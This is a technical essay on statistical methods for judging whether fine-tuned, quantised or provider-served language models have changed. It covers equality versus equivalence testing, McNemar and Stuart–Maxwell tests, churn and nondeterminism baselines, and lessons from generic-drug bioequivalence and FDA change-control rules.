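All the methods that Chauvin and colleagues compared in 2025 had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. But the experiment used the same very low learning rate for both. Developers usually choose a much higher rate for LoRA, so real LoRA updates are probably easier to detect.

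In live use, log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, but no provider confirmed any of them. The border-input method flagged 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One of those flags matched a public notice from Together AI that it had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a newer one.

### Is the equality null always false after fine-tuning?

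A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so almost any change to its weights changes some of those probabilities. They would all stay exactly the same only by coincidence, or if the update were so small that rounding erased it. Sorting the outputs into bins hardly helps, because the refusal rates before and after fine-tuning are very unlikely to be exactly equal. Some statisticians have argued for this reason that testing an exact null hypothesis is pointless, since we know in advance that it's false and the result depends only on how much data we collect.

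Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's refusal rate from 15.0% to 15.1%, a change few customers would notice. By the noncentrality formula, the chance of a significant result with 200 answers from each version is barely above the 5% expected if nothing had changed. With two million answers from each, the chance is 80%, and with 20 million it is close to 100%. The team can therefore get the result it prefers by choosing its sample size.

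*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can report on their own computations, used more than 11,000 paired trials. With that many trials, even an effect far too small to matter would be statistically significant, so the study reports the smallest margin within which its data could establish equivalence.

The result also depends on the size of the difference and the choice of statistic. A significant result from a small sample indicates a fairly large difference. When Gao and colleagues swapped in a model from outside the Llama family, about 250 completions were enough to detect it every time. But no amount of data would be enough for the matching-positions test to distinguish the two models that give opposite advice about aspirin and alcohol, even though the equality null is false for them.

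The argument undermines the usual reading of a non-significant result after fine-tuning, though it doesn't make every test of equality uninformative. If the null hypothesis was false from the start, failing to reject it can only mean that the test had too little power or didn't measure the behaviour that changed.

### Changes that are supposed to make no difference

The equality null makes more sense when nobody intended to change the model's behaviour. If a company moves a model to new servers or installs faster software, the outputs should have the same distribution as before, and a systematic difference may reveal a bug. Kübler and colleagues recommend their paired test for checking compressed models and the software that runs models. A customer who pays for one model and receives another also has a legitimate complaint, even if the substitute is just as good.

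Even here, strict equality can be too demanding. Gao and colleagues considered a provider faithful if it matched either the full-precision or the half-precision weights. They tested the provider against both and failed it only if both p-values were below 0.01. If the provider serves one of the two versions, the test against that version rejects at most 1% of the time, so the combined rule gives false alarms no more often than that.

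In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 commercial endpoints the researchers checked failed. The 20 passes are weaker evidence than the failures because the combined rule reduces power. On Wikipedia prompts, it would have detected 8-bit quantisation of the smaller Llama 3 only 7% of the time. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. However, the paper states that no provider learned the results before publication.

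A failed test doesn't show that the model has become worse. Two of the endpoints that failed served the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and both differed significantly from the reference in nearly every repetition on a set of 20 programming tasks. The Fireworks endpoint solved 68% of the tasks, against 67% for the full-precision weights, while the Groq endpoint solved 26%. A customer could not have told from the p-values which endpoint to worry about. A variant that the audit accepts can also perform worse. The audit accepted the half-precision weights as faithful, but they solved only 39% of the tasks.

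Across all the pairs they compared, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on these tasks. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), another method for auditing providers, found little association between its distances and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but the most extreme deviations coincided with declining success on Terminal-Bench, where a model carries out long tasks on a computer. A difference that is harmless in a short answer may accumulate over hundreds of steps, so a team should measure the effect on the kind of work its users do.

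A difference can also come from outside the model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) audit LLM resellers by asking for choices from short lists, such as letters or colours, and comparing the counts. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. For some models, a minor change to the settings produced a significant result even though the model was the same. If a company edited its system prompt (the model's standing instructions) on the day it deployed a fine-tuned version, it would not know which change the test had detected.

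### Comparing a model with itself

Even at the lowest temperature, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025). Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), identified varying server load as the main reason nearly all hosted models behave this way. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that may differ.

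*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by the same company in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it always generated its most likely token.

Hardware adds more variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models in 12 setups, combining two kinds of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, with no change to the weights. Software that fixes the order of the additions removes the variation on one type of processor but slows the main calculations by about 20%, and different types of processor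 can still produce different results.

This can spoil a regression check. If a team tests the old model in March on one type of processor and the new one in June on another, the comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the hardware. The team can avoid this by rerunning the old model alongside the new one on the same machines with the same settings.

The team should also run the old model twice and compare the two sets of answers exactly as it will compare old with new. Repeating this many times shows how large the statistic gets when nothing has changed. Gao and colleagues calculated their p-values in much the same way, drawing both samples from the original model 1,000 times. When they tested eight models against themselves at the 0.05 level, the false-alarm rates were between 4% and 7%, roughly the 5% expected.

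Without such a baseline, a raw distance is hard to interpret. A distance can't be negative, so random variation pushes it above zero even when the model hasn't changed. On Bruckner's scale from 0 to 1, two halves of a single model's answers were typically 0.140 apart, two providers serving the same model 0.227, and two different models 0.463. A team that measured 0.15 between its old and new versions would have found almost nothing beyond random variation.

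The same applies to churn, the share of items on which two models' scored results differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites earlier tests of ChatGPT models in which a single version gave inconsistent results on 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated questions. If the old model gives inconsistent results on 7% of items, churn of 8% after fine-tuning is mostly ordinary variation.

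If some of this variation is acceptable in normal use, the baseline should include it. Karvonen and colleagues pool results from several legitimate setups and flag only what falls outside their combined range. As with *API-TAIL*, the wider range can hide small changes. For one Qwen model, the difference between two kinds of processor obscured a small increase in temperature that the test detected well when the hardware matched.

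A self-comparison can't show whether a check would detect a real change, since a check that never detected anything would also pass. Kaplan therefore also fine-tunes models on medical advice in which a known share is subtly harmful, and measures how the results change. One of the two models can reason step by step before answering. With reasoning on, its answers barely changed until the harmful share reached 90%, but with reasoning off, the same fine-tuned models' answers shifted steadily as the share rose. A team that checked only with reasoning on would have found no difference between a model trained on correct advice and one trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful.

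## Generic drugs: how regulators stopped accepting a non-significant difference

Drug regulators have long had to decide what counts as evidence that two products are the same. A generic drug has the same active ingredient and dose as the original brand, but the body may absorb it differently. In the early 1970s, reports of poisoning from digoxin, a heart drug, caused public concern. According to *Bioequivalence*, a British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased how much digoxin patients absorbed from its tablets.

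To compare a generic with the original, a company usually gives both to a few dozen healthy volunteers. Half take the generic first and half the original, and researchers measure the drug in their blood. Each volunteer serves as their own comparison, much as each prompt does when two models answer it.

For years, drug companies in the United States tested the null hypothesis of no difference and, if the study had enough power, took a non-significant result as evidence of equivalence. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Schuirmann, a statistician at the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explained why this was a mistake.

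### The power approach

Under the power approach, a generic passed if its difference from the original was non-significant at the 0.05 level and the test had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the margin, commonly 20% of the original's average.

There is a reasonable argument for this approach. If the products differed by 20%, a test with 80% power would probably have found a difference. It didn't, so the true difference is probably smaller. The power condition also prevents the worst abuse of non-significant results. The trial of treatments for bleeding, which had 5% power, would have failed that condition. The approach also avoids the mistake of "observed power", because it uses a difference chosen in advance and takes only the amount of random variation from the data.

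Schuirmann found that the approach gives perverse results. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the study has 10 degrees of freedom, as it would with 12 volunteers. TOST, the method he recommended instead, requires the 90% confidence interval to lie within 20 units of zero. In the table below, the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated difference. The first two rows are his, and the last two apply the same rules to invented results.

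| Estimated difference | Standard error | Power approach | 90% interval | TOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | Passes | −0.9 to 20.9 | Fails |
| 10 | 2 | Fails | 6.4 to 13.6 | Passes |
| 14 | 6.4 | Passes | 2.4 to 25.6 | Fails |
| 2 | 0.7 | Fails | 0.7 to 3.3 | Passes |

A company that measured a difference of 10 units could fail because its study was too precise. The study in the last row shows that the products differ by only a few units, but it fails because the difference is statistically significant. The study in the third row passes, even though its difference is seven times as large.

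The same thing can happen with language models. Suppose a team tests 4,000 answers each from the original model and the fine-tuned one, with a margin of 1 percentage point, and finds unsafe rates of 2.0% and 2.6%. The difference is not significant and the test has just over 80% power to detect a 1-point difference, so the fine-tuned model passes. With 100,000 answers from each and rates of 2.00% and 2.15%, it fails, because the difference is smaller but significant.

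The power approach also doesn't control the chance of passing a product that should fail. Many users thought this chance was 5%, the level of the test, and others thought it was 20%, which is 100% minus the required power of 80%. Schuirmann calculated that its maximum was about 6% with 10 degrees of freedom, 10% with 40 and 12% with 100, and that it approached 20% as the degrees of freedom increased. In very precise studies, the chance of passing a product that should fail dropped almost to zero, but so did the chance of passing some acceptable products. For example, when the margin was eight times the standard error, a product whose true difference was about 60% of the margin would almost never pass.

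### Two one-sided tests

Suppose a team uses TOST to test the equivalence null with a margin of 1 percentage point. It collects 3,360 answers from each model and finds 67 unsafe answers from the old model and 80 from the new one.

1. Estimate the difference, d, and its standard error, SE. Here d is 0.39 points and SE is 0.36.
2. Test the hypothesis that the true change is a fall of 1 point or more. The test statistic is (d + 1)/SE, or about 3.9. The cutoff for a one-sided test at the 0.05 level is 1.645, so the team rejects this hypothesis.
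3. Test the hypothesis that the true change is a rise of 1 point or more. The statistic is (1 − d)/SE, or about 1.72, so the team rejects this too.
4. Conclude that the change is smaller than the margin, because both tests rejected. The overall p-value is the larger of the two, 0.043.

Both tests reject exactly when d − 1.645 × SE is above −1 and d + 1.645 × SE is below +1. Those two values are the ends of the ordinary 90% confidence interval, so TOST is equivalent to checking whether that interval lies inside the margin. Here the interval runs from −0.20 to +0.97 points. One more unsafe answer from the new model would have pushed the upper end just past +1.

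A 90% interval gives a 5% error rate because the true change can't be both a large rise and a large fall. If it is a rise of 1 point or more, the team wrongly passes the model only if the test in step 3 gives the wrong result, which happens at most 5% of the time.

*Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* acknowledges that TOST isn't the most powerful test, though it is the most widely used for comparing two groups. Hauck and Anderson proposed a rival test that passes more products. Schuirmann objected that it takes the difference between the two one-sided p-values as the overall p-value. A study with one-sided p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 provides almost no evidence about either limit, but their test would give it an overall p-value of 0.04 and pass it.

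The FDA's 1992 guidance established the rule for generics, described in *Bioequivalence*, that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two averages must lie entirely between 80% and 125%. The range is uneven around 100% because analysts work with logarithms, and on that scale the two limits are equally far from 100% (1/0.8 = 1.25).

### Why the example needs 3,360 responses

Suppose both models give unsafe answers 2% of the time, so the true difference is zero. The team wants an 80% chance of showing that the difference is below 1 point. For n independent responses from each model, the standard error is √(2 × 0.02 × 0.98/n), and the calculation gives

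n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98/0.01² ≈ 3,360

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and the 1.28 comes from the 80% chance of passing. When the true difference is zero, chance can push the estimate too close to either limit, so the 20% chance of failing splits into 10% on each side. A normally distributed quantity lands more than 1.28 standard errors above its mean 10% of the time. A standard power calculation would use 0.84, which leaves 20% on one side and is correct when the estimate can fail in only one direction. Using 0.84 here would give about 2,420 responses and only a 60% chance of passing.

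If the team would welcome a fall in unsafe answers, it can drop the test in step 2 and show only that the rate hasn't risen by 1 point or more. This is a non-inferiority test, and the correct figures for it are 0.84 and 2,420 responses.

Despite its reputation for requiring large samples, equivalence testing needs fewer responses here than a conventional test, which would need about 3,830 per model for 80% power to detect a rise from 2% to 3%. The equivalence figure of 3,360 is optimistic, though, because it assumes that fine-tuning changed nothing. If the unsafe rate actually rose by half a point, 3,360 responses would give only a 39% chance of passing, and raising that to 80% would take about 10,900.

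Small safety sets cannot pass this test. When both models have an observed unsafe rate of 2%, the interval fits inside a 1-point margin only if each model has given at least about 1,060 responses. AdvBench has 520 prompts, which is too few unless the analysis gains precision from pairing the two models' answers to each prompt.

The simple formula fails when neither model gives an unsafe answer. The standard error is then zero, so the check would pass even with only ten answers from each model. Score-based and exact intervals avoid this, and a team testing for rare failures should use one of them.

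### Passing on every behaviour

A team will usually want to certify several behaviours, such as refusals, unsafe answers and garbled text. It needs no correction for multiple testing if it runs an equivalence test on each behaviour and requires the model to pass every one, whereas running equality tests on all of them would require a correction to limit false alarms.

To see why, suppose the unsafe rate has changed by more than its margin and everything else is the same. The team can certify this model only if the test on unsafe answers wrongly passes it, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Adding nine more tests that the model must also pass cannot raise this chance. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection–union test. TOST has the same structure, since both of its tests must reject.

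The exemption applies only to the claim that every behaviour stayed inside its margin. If the team tests ten behaviours and reports only those that pass, it has ten chances to make a false claim and should correct for multiple comparisons.

An unchanged model is also much less likely to pass every test. If it has an 80% chance of passing each one and the tests are independent, it passes all five of five tests 33% of the time and all ten of ten tests 11% of the time. With ten behaviours like the unsafe answers, the team would need about 6,070 responses per model instead of 3,360 to restore the overall chance to 80%. Testing one distance between whole histograms avoids the need to pass several tests, but then a single margin has to cover every kind of change.

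### Who chooses the margin, and who bears the risk

Schuirmann wanted the margin set by experts in medicine and biopharmaceutics, "not by the statistician!" A developer can't simply borrow the drug margin. Applied to an unsafe rate of 2%, the range from 80% to 125% would allow rates from 1.6% to 2.5%. That may be a sensible requirement, but showing that it is met would take about 16,900 responses per model.

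A margin that sounds small can permit a lot of harm. On a service that gives a million answers a month, a margin of 1 percentage point allows 10,000 more unsafe answers each month. If the old rate was 2%, that is a 50% increase. The team should first decide how many additional failures it could defend to the people affected, and then work out the sample size. If it can't collect that many responses, it should report that the check was inconclusive rather than widen the margin, because a wider margin would allow more failures than it could defend.

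Another way to justify a margin is to calculate how much of an earlier improvement it would allow to be lost. *A victim of its own progress*, a 2026 article on migraine drugs, argues that margins for comparisons with an existing drug should be based at least partly on how much better that drug did than a placebo. If safety training cut a model's unsafe answers from 10% to 2%, a margin of 1 percentage point would allow a later update to undo one-eighth of that improvement.

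A test can wrongly pass a worse model, which puts users at risk, or wrongly fail an acceptable one, which the developer then has to test again. Testing the null hypothesis of equality limits how often an acceptable model fails, whereas TOST limits how often a worse one passes. The 5% level is only a convention, so a team could demand stronger evidence when the harm is severe. At the 1% level, the example would require about 5,100 responses per model.

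Regulators set the standard a drug company must meet, whereas a developer checking its own fine-tuned model usually chooses its own margin and has an interest in making it wide. If the developer published the margin and the reasons for it before testing, outsiders could at least object.

No margin can fix a test that doesn't measure the right thing. *Through the looking glass* warns that a non-inferiority trial can succeed because it could not tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A check on a language model has the same weakness if the prompts are too easy or the judge misses most unsafe answers, because the original and fine-tuned models then look equally safe. Collecting more responses then makes a mistaken pass more likely. Drug researchers can sometimes add a placebo group to check that their trial would detect a poor treatment. Kaplan's models, trained on known shares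 of harmful advice, provide a similar check for language model tests.

### Confidence intervals and Bayesian regions

A team could skip the formal test and report the confidence interval, which uses the same arithmetic and is more informative than "passed". In the example, the interval runs from −0.20 to +0.97, so a customer with a 1-point margin could accept the model and one with a half-point margin could reject it. The team should still fix its own margin in advance.

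Bayesian analysts call the range inside the margin a region of practical equivalence. They combine the data with a prior distribution, which describes their earlier beliefs about the difference, to calculate the probability that the true difference lies in that region. With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible, that probability is about 96% in the example. People often mistake a p-value for this kind of probability.

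The conclusion also depends on the decision rule. One common rule requires the whole 95% Bayesian interval to lie inside the equivalence region. Here that interval runs from about −0.3 to +1.1 points, so the result would be inconclusive under this rule, even though the probability of equivalence is above 95%.

The choice of prior can matter much more. Suppose the team is confident that fine-tuning changed little, and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of half a point. Before the team tests any answers, this prior already gives a 95% probability that the difference is less than 1 point. The prior may be reasonable if many similar updates turned out to be harmless, but a sceptical reader should ask what the result would be without it.

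### Approving updates to medical AI in advance

A manufacturer of medical AI can describe its intended updates in a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to the FDA. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those updates after approval without a new application for each. Under the current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should include a description of the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

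The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance asks manufacturers to specify their performance measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance, and to keep the test data separate from the training data. They should also check the performance that an update isn't meant to affect. If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must not release that update. The section on performance evaluation leaves the numerical margins to the manufacturer's plan. The FDA then reviews the plan, so the agency can reject a lenient margin before anyone has seen the results.

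These plans suit narrow, predictable changes better than the fine-tuning of a general chatbot. The 2024 version recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific modifications that the manufacturer can verify. In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper and asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

### How acceptable losses add up

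Suppose a company updates its model four times, and each update raises the unsafe rate by 0.4 points. Each version is within a 1-point margin of the one before, but the rate has risen from 2% to 3.6%. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen without any statistical errors, because each claim of equivalence can be true.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other.

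In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one model to the next. In another, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

| Approval policy | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
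|---|---|---|
| Keep the original model | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the original only | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with the last approved model only | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with every approved model, with stricter error control | 0.778 | 0.799 |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with its predecessor let sensitivity fall by 7 points and specificity by about as much. Comparing each update only with the original model prevented this. But in the second simulation the original model was poor, so later models could lose much of their improvement and still pass.

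In its 2024 version, the FDA asks for comparisons with both the original and the last modified device, and for an assessment of the cumulative impact of the changes. Two comparisons are much better than one, but they can still miss a gradual decline. If a model improves from 70% to 80% accuracy and then gets worse in small steps, each update can be close to the one before it and still above the original. A developer could catch this by also comparing each update with the best version so far.

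Repeated testing also makes a bad approval more likely. If a company proposes twenty unacceptable updates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The strictest policy that Feng and colleagues tried therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals over a moving window of proposals. This limit also delays good updates. In a simulation where every proposed model was a clear improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753 under this policy, compared with 0.771 when each model only had to beat its predecessor. The researchers suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

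These guarantees also assume that the models keep their relative ranking over time. When Feng and colleagues simulated a setting where the ranking changed frequently, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, whereas keeping the original model would have given 0.773. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses approval when the data shift in this way. A chatbot's users also change what they ask for, so the original model's old scores may no longer be a fair standard for the new version. The developer should keep the original available and rerun it on current prompts.

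## Claims that compressed models match their originals

Large language models are expensive to run, so developers often release compressed versions. The most common methods are quantisation, which lowers the precision of the weights, and pruning, which sets some of them to zero. Developers usually claim that a compressed model is about as good as the original, based on a small difference in benchmark scores. Teams rely on the same kind of evidence when they release a fine-tuned model.

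In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Amogh Singh examined 17 claims that a compressed model matches its original, taken from research papers, model cards (the documentation released with a model) and software vendors' pages. Of the 16 that met the criteria for inclusion, none stated in advance a margin of acceptable difference. Ten described the difference only in words such as "negligible", and six reported a numerical result, such as the share of the original's score that the compressed model kept. None of the sources released the individual answers for the benchmarks behind its claim, so outsiders can't redo the comparison. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to show how common these omissions are.

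### Equal scores, different answers

Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public question-by-question results. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, while median churn, the share of questions that one version got right and the other got wrong, was 12%. Both versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, a set of 198 geography questions, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong.

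A difference in accuracy is a net figure, because losses and gains cancel. In a controlled experiment, Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested both versions on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Both methods use sample text to decide how to round the weights, so Singh repeated the experiment with five different samples. The table gives the average results.

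| | AWQ right | AWQ wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ right | 65.16% | 9.12% | 74.28% |
| GPTQ wrong | 8.54% | 17.18% | 25.72% |
| Total | 73.70% | 26.30% | 100% |

Switching from GPTQ to AWQ lowers accuracy by 0.58 points, but 17.66% of the answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. That share is about 30 times the drop in accuracy. Singh chose this case because it is easy to read, but it is the most extreme of eight, and the median ratio is about 13.

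A chi-square test of homogeneity uses only the totals, 74.28% and 73.70%, and gives p = 0.77. The p-value would be the same for any churn from 0.58% to 52%, since those totals are compatible with the whole range. More questions wouldn't solve the problem, because if losses and gains balanced exactly, both models would have the same probability for each bin. Homogeneity would then be true, and not rejecting it would be correct.

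Compression corrects nearly as many answers as it spoils. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) called both kinds of change "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. Six quantisation schemes kept accuracy within 2 points of the original on seven benchmarks, but all except one produced many flips, up to 13.6%. Corrections nearly offset losses because a model is usually less confident in its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. When the researchers compressed a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers on the multiple-choice exam MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

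Suppose a model with those rates originally gets half the questions right. Compression turns 2.5% of all its answers from right to wrong and changes another 6.6% that were already wrong. Accuracy stays the same if 38% of that second group become right, which is only slightly more than the one in three expected by chance with three other options. Earlier work cited in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) supports this account. It found that quantisation did most harm on questions where the original model was already unsure.

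### McNemar's test

When both models answer the same questions, a team can use McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It ignores the questions on which the models agree and compares the number lost, b, with the number gained, c:

X² = (b − c)²/(b + c)

Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with part of its working memory stored at 8-bit precision. Out of 25,282 questions, the compressed model got 1,241 wrong that the original had answered correctly, and 1,042 right that the original had missed, so accuracy fell from 42.43% to 41.65%. A chi-square test comparing those two counts has one degree of freedom.

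| Test | Standard error of the change | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square on the totals | 0.44 points | 3.2 | 0.07 |
| McNemar | 0.19 points | 17.3 | 0.00003 |

A team using the chi-square test would report no significant change. The test treats the two sets of answers as separate samples, so it allows for one model happening to get harder questions. With n questions and an accuracy of p, it estimates the variance of the difference as about 2p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.49/n here. Because both models had the same questions, the variance is actually about the churn divided by n, or 0.09/n.

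The chi-square test therefore overstates the standard error by a factor of 2.3. With this much churn, it would flag two equally accurate models in about 1 in 190,000 comparisons, instead of the intended 1 in 20. It would also miss many real losses in accuracy, which makes "no change" far too easy to report. In an equivalence test, the same mistake makes the confidence interval too wide, so a good model is harder to certify.

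Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version of McNemar's test. If two models are equally accurate, a changed answer is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c coin tosses. The chance of 1,241 or more heads in 2,283 tosses is about 0.000017. This test detected a loss of 0.3 points in the larger Llama model. It can detect only losses, so a team that also wants to detect unexpected gains needs the two-sided version.

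The exact McNemar test is conservative when few answers change. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* favours a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. If 16 answers change from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.052 and the mid-p value is 0.035.

Pooling benchmarks can hide a loss here too. An 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.11 points across six benchmarks, and the pooled test gave p = 0.21. But on the science questions in GPQA, 17 answers changed from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Kübler and colleagues also test whether the largest drop on any benchmark is bigger than chance would explain, which gave p = 0.014. Their third test combines the benchmarks with Fisher's method, and they flag a model if any of the three tests is significant. In principle this could raise the false-alarm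 rate to 15%, though it stayed lower in their simulations.

McNemar's test detects an imbalance between losses and gains, so it can't detect churn when the losses and gains balance. For a single run with the GSM8K percentages above, it gives p = 0.66. For the 34 losses and 34 gains in geography, it gives p = 1. A team that cares about churn has to report it separately.

### More than two bins

The Stuart–Maxwell test extends McNemar's test to more than two categories. Suppose the customer-service team had given the same 200 prompts to both models and sorted the answers into three categories. These numbers are invented, but the totals come from the earlier example.

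| Old model | New model complies | New model: partial or other | New model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 120 | 4 | 6 | 130 |
| Partial or other | 2 | 35 | 3 | 40 |
| Refuses | 0 | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 122 | 40 | 38 | 200 |

The test compares the row totals with the column totals. The old total minus the new one is 8 for "complies", 0 for "partial or other" and −8 for "refuses". These always sum to zero, so the team can drop one bin, here the middle one. The statistic is

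X² = dᵀV⁻¹d

where d lists the remaining differences, 8 and −8. The matrix V describes how much the prompts moved. Its diagonal entries are the numbers of prompts that entered or left each bin, which are 12 for "complies" and 10 for "refuses". The other entries are minus the number that moved between those two bins in either direction, which is −6. The result is 7.6 on two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins, and p = 0.02. With only two bins, the formula reduces to McNemar's.

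A chi-square test on the same totals gives a statistic of 1.2 and p = 0.55. Only 16 prompts changed bins, so the Stuart–Maxwell p-value is approximate. A permutation test that randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" within each prompt would be safer. For refusals alone, nine prompts changed to a refusal and one changed from a refusal to another response, so the exact McNemar p-value is also 0.02. When the team used different prompts for each model, the same totals of 30 and 38 refusals gave p = 0.29.

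Medical researchers use the Stuart–Maxwell test on before-and-after surveys. *Pilot study of a culturally sensitive intervention to promote genetic counseling*, for example, applied it to questions with three possible answers. Like McNemar's test, the Stuart–Maxwell test doesn't detect changes that cancel out. Its statistic is zero whenever as many prompts enter each bin as leave it, however many moved.

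### Churn in a model nobody changed

Kübler and colleagues object to using flips to judge whether a model has got worse. They ran an unaltered Llama 3.1 8B in several ways that should make no difference, and its scores on some questions still changed.

| Comparison with the first run | Churn |
|---|---|
| Same command, run again | 1.31% |
| One processor instead of eight | 2.40% |
| Older type of processor | 2.73% |
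| Different software | 2.76% |
| 8-bit weights and calculations (FP8) | 8.71% |
| 8-bit working memory | 9.03% |

The last two versions have nearly the same churn, but the second-to-last gained 0.04 points of accuracy and the last lost 0.79. A rule that flags churn above 5%, which Kübler and colleagues derive from a remark by Dutta and colleagues, would flag both. Kübler and colleagues argue that flips have no principled null hypothesis, because harmless rounding errors cause them too. McNemar's test has a clear null hypothesis, which is that losses and gains are equally likely.

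This is a good objection to a fixed threshold. It also suggests that some of the churn in Singh's records is ordinary variation, especially among the newer models, where the median was only 4.8%. But a team can test whether the new model's churn exceeds the churn between two runs of the old one. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes a study by Blagojevich and Sunderland that reports quantisation effects as the excess over the flips caused by restarts and by changes in software or batching. By that standard, the FP8 model did change. A team that cares only about accuracy could reasonably call this a false alarm, but a customer who relied on one of the lost answers would disagree.

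The baseline has to come from the same tasks. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, a set of competition problems for which the model writes out a solution. Churn was 6.56% on MATH and zero on four of the other five benchmarks.

Counting only the answers that switched between right and wrong also understates how much the outputs changed. In the GSM8K comparison, another 11% of the answers changed from one wrong number to another. According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, Almeida Felicio found in 19 language models that the flip rate was close to the average total variation distance between the original's and the compressed model's answer probabilities. That average compares the models question by question. Pooling all the questions and counting only right and wrong answers gives a total variation distance of just 0.0058 in the GSM8K example, the same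 as the difference in accuracy.

### How many questions a paired equivalence test needs

To certify accuracy within a margin, a team can run TOST on the paired results. It estimates the change as d = (c − b)/n, with a standard error of

SE = √(((b + c)/n − d²)/n)

and checks whether the 90% interval, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies inside the margin. For the Llama model with 8-bit working memory, the interval runs from −1.10 to −0.48 points. The model is therefore significantly worse than the original and also equivalent to it within 2 points. It would fail with a margin of 1 point.

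Most of the comparisons in Singh's records were too small to show either equivalence or a difference. Among the newer models, 17% passed an equivalence test (TOST) with a 2-point margin, 6% showed a significant difference, and 78% did neither. Among the older ones, 69% did neither.

Singh calculates how many questions a test needs for an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × churn/margin²

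The 0.84 in Singh's formula is too small. The correct figure is 1.28, as in the unsafe-answers example. Singh's appendix on the method justifies the one-sided 1.645 but doesn't discuss the 0.84. The number of questions from Singh's formula gives only a 60% chance of passing, and reaching 80% takes 39% more questions.

| Benchmark | Median churn | Singh's requirement | Requirement for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
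| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| WinoGrande (common-sense reasoning) | 9.2% | 1,416 | about 1,960 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

These figures are for a margin of 2 points, and a 1-point margin would require four times as many questions. GPQA is harder than MMLU but requires about a third as many questions, because the number needed depends on churn rather than difficulty. Treating the two sets of answers as separate samples would raise the MMLU figure to about 10,700.

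The comparison of GPTQ and AWQ used 1,000 questions but needs about 3,780, rather than Singh's 2,730. Even 3,780 is enough only if the methods are equally accurate. If the true difference were the observed 0.58 points, the chance of passing with 3,780 questions would fall to about 65%, and restoring it to 80% would take about 5,400 questions.

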